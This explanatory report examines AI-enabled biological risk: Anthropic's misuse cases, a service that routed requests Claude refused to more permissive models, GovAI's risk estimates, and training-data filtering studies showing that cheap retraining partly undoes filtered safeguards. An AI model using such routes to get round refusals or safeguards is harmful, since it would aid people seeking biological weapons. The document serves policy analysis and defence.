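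Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would be unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. This is a better argument against restricting models that already have an open-weight equal than against safeguards on the most capable ones. It also assumes that open-weight developers will keep releasing permissive models, though Muse Glimmer and Beam show that some already release stricter ones, which should at least deter casual users.

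SecureBio plans to grade the quality of the answers that models give to BioTIER's dangerous prompts. The case for worrying about model shopping will be much stronger if the permissive models answer accurately, but if their answers are mostly wrong, a low refusal rate will matter less than it seems to now.

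## Attempted misuse reported by Anthropic in September 2026

In July 2026, SecureBio warned about model shopping, in which a person tries other models after one refuses a request. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that someone had built a service that did this automatically. The service's customers were life scientists, and Anthropic did not know whether any of them meant harm.

### Five cases involving trained scientists

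Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report concerns hacking, surveillance, fraud and propaganda. The biology chapter describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could also help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

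The best-known case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filters blocked a scientist's request for help with a grant application. Volz reported in the New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the scientist wanted funding for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but Anthropic was especially concerned because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, head of its threat intelligence team, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

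In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. For a third user, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers described their aims as largely medical.

Anthropic's filters blocked the May application and restricted the bird flu researcher to two of the company's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be limited and mostly clerical. But the filters let through most of the work in the other three cases, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus.

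Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The researchers themselves may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If an employer hides the purpose of the work from its own scientists, an AI company is unlikely to discover it from their chatbot conversations alone.

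Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published evidence doesn't establish that, because Anthropic reached no conclusion about the purpose of the research in any of the five cases.

Anthropic chose the five cases as its most notable examples, and most of what it sees is less worrying. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company said it did not regard the five cases as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent.

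Weber and Anthropic both want developers to offer the most advanced biology help only to researchers they have vetted. Anthropic argues that a filter alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when the same request could come from a legitimate researcher or someone who intends harm. The developer of an open-weight model cannot apply this restriction to people who download it.

### Where the refused requests went

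While investigating the May application, Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked refusals, and built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also reported this arrangement. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later changed the service to send biology requests to other, more permissive models.

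This is the most important finding for the debate about weakly safeguarded models because it shows that at least one supplier considered the difference in refusals between models worth exploiting. The platform's software chose a permissive model for its customers, so if Claude refused a request, they would get the answer from another model without having to find one themselves.

It is unclear whether open-weight models were involved, because Anthropic did not name the competitor or say whether its weights were public. The competitor's model could have been closed, since SecureBio found that Gemini 2.5, a closed model, answered dangerous prompts almost as readily as DeepSeek's open-weight model did. Anthropic also did not report what the other models answered, so outsiders cannot judge whether the answers were correct or useful. The customers may have been honest scientists who were tired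 of refusals.

If the competitor's model was closed, its developer could act on a warning, and Anthropic says it shared its findings with the affected AI companies. But no company could have cut off the operator's access if the operator was running downloaded weights on its own computers.

In the bird flu case, the researcher made a similar shift within Anthropic's own range of models. Anthropic considers it a success that its filters pushed the researcher towards weaker models with fewer safeguards. That is reasonable as long as the less protected models are weak. One of the two models was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. By late 2026, a person in the same position could use Kimi K3, which is permissive but not weak. Pushing people away from a strict model achieves less as permissive models improve.

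Some of the improvement in those models may come from Claude. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of covertly training models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says its research shows that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied conversations contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. It published no measurements with this claim, which concerns its competitors. If Anthropic is right, a closed model's answers could help create a permissive rival even if the closed model has strict safeguards on biology questions.

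### What nobody can see

Anthropic could find these cases because every request to Claude passes through a service it can monitor. Nobody can monitor the use of downloaded weights in a comparable way.

Two cases elsewhere in the report involved AI models that users ran locally, where Anthropic could not monitor them. A user in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring the country's mobile phones. Anthropic banned the user's account, which ended Claude's help with the software, but the finished system ran on a local model and was unaffected. In the other case, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences while also running a model on an internal network. Anthropic knows about both local models only because the people running them also used Claude.

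Anthropic looked for misuse and published some of what it found, so having five published cases for Claude and none for Kimi does not show that people misuse Claude more. Even for Claude, the report covers only misuse that the company noticed.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no one is seriously misusing an open-weight model for biology. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of such misuse, and a 2% chance that the public would hear about any such misuse. If no report appears, the probability of misuse falls only to (0.20 × 0.98) ÷ (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80), or 19.7%. For a closed service that would detect and report half of all such misuse, the same lack of reports would lower the probability from 20% to 11%. The lack of reports also doesn't support the belief that misuse of open models is common.

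Misuse of open-weight models can sometimes be detected, since hosting companies can keep records. A person who wants to act on a model's advice also has to obtain materials and equipment, and may attract the attention of suppliers, colleagues or the police. The lack of a known attack is therefore better evidence about misuse than the lack of reports about what people have asked.

Researchers can also learn about misuse through interviews, which do not depend on a company's records. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but she found no work on biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Her interviews reached only people who had left the group and were willing to talk.

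### Who has attempted biological attacks

Biological attacks are very rare. They make up about 1 in 5,800 of the terrorist attacks in the database RAND cited in 2024, or fewer than one a year.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government, had sent them. He already had the knowledge, the practical skill and access to a secure laboratory, so a chatbot could have done little to help him.

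Groups without that combination have been much less successful, even with money. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its attempts with biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a nerve gas and killed 13 people. The Islamic State governed and taxed millions of people but produced only crude chemical weapons. In Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, authorities accused people with links to jihadist groups of trying to make ricin, a plant poison. None carried out an attack with it.

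These failures had more than one cause, and missing information was probably not the main one for Aum, which had its own scientists. That supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that practical skill and organisation matter more than instructions. But the historical record leaves out anyone who had the motive but gave up before making an attempt because they didn't know where to start. A capable chatbot might make the most difference to such people.

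### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate risk from the results of AI tests. The paper covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic.

Righetti's model has six parts: the number of people at each level of training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, an allowance for those the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic (about 20%), and the deaths that would follow (about 2.5 million). He based these figures on past attacks, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

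He compares the present with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it would have to enable another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts like RAND's would also have to judge its attack plans satisfactory.

| Group | Number of people | Share able to make a virus, before and after | Would try each year, per million, before and after |
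|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Graduates in science and related subjects | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

In this scenario, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are less likely to try. The chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years rises from 1.5% to almost 10%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, although in most years nobody would die.

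The share of people who would try is perhaps the hardest figure to check. Nobody can measure a rate of 0.03 per million, and if the true rates were ten times lower, the final risk would be too. Righetti's 90% ranges reflect this kind of uncertainty. His range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the present and 0.15% to 13% for the future with AI, so the top of his range for the present is higher than his central estimate for the future.

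Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their own median estimate was a rise in yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. This gives some support to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers were responding to his model and evidence, so their agreement is not fully independent. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities. Human-caused epidemics are a broader category than Righetti's, but the proportional increase is similar.

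No public trial has shown that a model meets Righetti's first condition. Active Site's laboratory trial found no gain on its core tasks, but its margin of error included gains of up to almost 11 percentage points, so it narrowly failed to rule out an effect of the size Righetti describes. The comparison is rough because the trial used simpler tasks and models from mid-2025.

Righetti's estimate also has little bearing on the cases Anthropic reported. He deliberately excluded misuse by states, and the users in those cases were working scientists, some of them in state-supported research. A model might help such scientists more than it helps novices, but there are far fewer of them, and their institutions may restrain them or direct them towards harm.

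### Rare attacks and very large harm

Sceptics can explain the historical record without assuming that terrorists lack information. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. In 2016, a man with guns and no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax. Anyone who mainly wants to kill people has little reason to spend months on a pathogen that may not work.

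*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes AI's likely effect on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It also quotes the criticism that claims in this field often reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Anthropic's five cases don't refute that criticism, since none involved a known terrorist or a demonstrated weapon.

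These arguments apply well to organised groups, but they are less reassuring about open-weight models than they seem. CSIS expects terrorists to rely on commercial models and open-source tools rather than build their own. Open-weight models are already cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. They lack reliability for this purpose, but their test scores have been rising quickly.

A second paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, acknowledges that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff still hinders misuse but argues that these barriers are weakening. One reason it gives is that open-source models lie outside companies' safety systems.

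People who take the risk seriously can also accept that nearly all terrorists will choose guns and bombs. They worry because an epidemic, unlike a shooting, can keep spreading. Righetti's central figure for one epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, as many as about 51,000 attacks like the one in Orlando would cause. Even a very small chance of such an epidemic can therefore justify precautions that would be excessive for most crimes.

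The past also cannot show how small the chance is. The probability of 50 years without an epidemic of this kind would have been 93% at a yearly risk of 0.15%, and 61% at a yearly risk of 1%. Fifty years without one is therefore compatible with both of Righetti's central estimates, and nearly all of that period came before capable chatbots.

The two sides disagree less about the present than they seem to. Righetti's starting figure of 0.15% is already based on the assumptions that very few people want to start an epidemic and that most could not do it. The two sides disagree mainly about how much AI would change either fact, and the historical record can't settle that.

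### The Belfer Center's prediction about open weights

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by four researchers including Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack that uses AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical.

Casper said in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a very large incident would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He and his colleagues count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The anthrax letters would not meet that standard on deaths alone.

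Casper's prediction is plausible, since attackers have an obvious reason to avoid a model that refuses their requests and reports them. It is also a fairly safe prediction, because it rules out only well-protected closed models. A major cyberattack could confirm it without providing any evidence about biological misuse. Because the prediction is about which model attackers would choose, not how likely an attack is, it could be correct without open-weight models having made biological attacks more common.

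Investigators could also find it difficult to check whether a model had helped an attacker. They could ask the company behind a closed model for its records, but if the attacker had run downloaded weights, the only record might be on the attacker's own computer. If investigators did not find that record, they might never learn that a model had been used.

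## Removing dangerous biology from training data

Removing a model's refusals would matter much less if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Researchers have tested this idea by filtering hazardous biology out of training data, and at least two developers of open-weight models have removed sensitive data before releasing a model.

### Why removal differs from refusal

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it processes a huge collection of text. Refusal training and unlearning come later, when the knowledge is already in the weights.

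If a model's pretraining text never covered a subject, removing the model's refusals will not give users information about that subject. Someone would first have to train the model on the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from the training text.

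The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The strict version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final training stage and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

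The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. Each question has four answer options, and always choosing the longest scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

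The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance over 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the best safeguards they had added to finished models, but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

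Replacing the missing biology with false information did not help. Models trained on deliberately wrong documents were at best slightly slower to learn the real material, and some scored higher on the hazardous questions than before.

The resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards but small compared with the cost of training a model. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that this much retraining would cost less than $100 in computing and be enough to reverse the safeguard.

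Good text may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its fairly harmless questions and documents, and that assembling truly dangerous material might take more expertise. They don't know how good the material would have to be. Filtering would therefore hinder a novice much more than a group with trained biologists, who could choose the right text but also need the model less.

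### Larger language models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. A model of that size might work out the filtered facts from the harmless text that remains. Casper and colleagues list whether this can happen among the field's unsolved questions, and they also don't know whether larger models would need more extensive filtering.

In encouraging results from 2026, filtering had a stronger effect on larger language models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found this, but the models were small, with up to 1.8 billion weights in one study and up to 5 billion in the other. No public study appears to have tested this on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

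Casper and colleagues report that filtering was also ineffective in practice, in gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. The evidence so far suggests that removing a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than removing a narrow topic.

Filtering may be harder to undo if developers also train the model during pretraining to do badly on the filtered text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medical text. A model with 1 billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same were true of hazardous biology, an attacker would need far more material. But the study used ordinary medical papers and a very small model.

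### Evo 2's missing viruses

Developers of specialised biology models have also filtered their training data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to keep the model from helping people design viruses that harm humans.

In 2025, two research teams showed that further training could partly undo the effect of the filtering. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black then tested whether this work still required a biologist. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, repeated it over a weekend in March 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work cost about $760, and Claude never refused a request.

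It is less clear how much ability the retraining restored. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed at random would in effect choose among four options for each one. For viruses that Lukosiute had kept out of the retraining, the typical number of options for Evo 2 fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The experiment is therefore better evidence that retraining has become easy than that it made Evo 2 dangerous. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model probably poses a low risk, partly because other public models already do better on relevant tasks.

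The Evo 2 studies could not show how much the filtering had achieved, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison by training protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. Larger unfiltered models were better than small ones at predicting the effects of mutations. With filtering, this improvement was 99% as large for non-viral proteins but only 36% as large for viral ones. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for some families there was almost none.

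Retraining on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring performance in a model as large as Kimi K3 would cost very roughly $40,000 to $75,000, which would deter most individuals but not a government. That estimate extrapolates a long way, especially since it goes from protein models to chatbots.

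### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot, whose Kimi models refuse few dangerous biology requests, announced in October 2026 that it had removed training data about hacking to make its next open-weight model safer. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with this data solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. The released version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the data therefore reduced the gain over K3 by only about a sixth.

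TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available to download. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks.

Moonshot AI's approach differed considerably from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training added. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security data from two stages after the main pretraining but kept general coding tasks. Whatever K3 had learned in pretraining probably remained. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to be good at. Knowledge of particular pathogens may be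 easier to separate because it comes from a small share of documents.

The accounts of the release do not mention removing biological data. Maier and Constantin mention only hacking, as does the news report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it probably has at least as much biological knowledge as K3.

Moonshot set a useful precedent by publishing scores with and without the removal. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it could adopt the same rule for biology. That rule would still let Moonshot release a model with any capability that closed models already had, even though closed models have safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks.

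### The cost to ordinary biology

Hazardous documents are rare, so a broad filter removes mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous and a filter removes 84,000, including all the hazardous ones. Almost 99% of the removed documents are harmless. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed many benign documents. *Deep Ignorance* found no overall loss of capability on subjects outside biology, but that offers little reassurance to someone who studies viruses to make vaccines.

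Better filters could reduce the amount of harmless biology removed, but probably not to zero. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causes, so a list of keywords cannot separate them. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences, putting a special marker before each one during training, and teaching the model to refuse questions about them. Models that retained more knowledge of the hazardous subject refused more precisely. This approach is attractive for a closed model, but in an open-weight model it would leave the knowledge available to anyone who removed the refusals.

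Closed models offer another way to make filtering less of a hindrance to legitimate research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive research only when a vetted scientist is using it. With an open-weight model, a laboratory could supply its own papers, but so could anyone else who had them.

Governments and research funders could also restrict the data itself. The protein models in the study by Maiwald and colleagues mostly needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict that family well, so limiting access to new data might work better than filtering one model at a time. This would not remove data that is already public. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios that she favours tiers of access that let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive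 datasets. Axios notes that restrictions could also slow science.

### Can web search replace the missing knowledge?

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. An AI agent with a search tool can find such passages itself. Because people routinely use models as agents in 2026, filtering may protect much less than a test without search suggests. Adding a second safeguard to the filtered models made them worse at using the passages, but none of the combinations held up against retraining and supplied text together.

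O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little if a search tool can find the information, because a person could use the tool without the model. They underestimate how much help people need with public information. In the computer-based trial, novices with models did far better than those with only the internet. A filtered model with a search tool might still provide much of that help by choosing sources and explaining them.

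The reply is stronger for rare knowledge. An agent running on a filtered model might struggle to answer questions like those in SecureBio's virology test, which non-experts failed even with a search engine. It would have to piece together scattered sources while having less background knowledge than an unfiltered model. Filtering is therefore most promising against the kind of information that worried Amodei, provided it also removes related research from which a strong model could work out the answer.

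Researchers could test this directly by giving some novices a filtered model with web search and others an unfiltered model with the same search tool. No such trial appears to be public, and without one nobody can say how well filtering protects against a person who uses the model as an agent.

### Checking orders for DNA

Some safeguards work whichever model a person uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Righetti and colleagues want governments to make this screening mandatory. They argue that a check at the point where a digital design becomes physical material would be harder for AI agents to get around than filtering or refusals.

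Screening also leaves models' knowledge of biology intact for students and doctors. According to Axios, the RAND report combines limits on sensitive information with controls on materials, detection of misuse and better preparation for outbreaks.

Screening also has gaps. It can only stop projects that depend on an order from a company that screens, and AI tools can design new sequences that existing screening software misses. But Righetti and colleagues think AI could also help companies recognise those designs.
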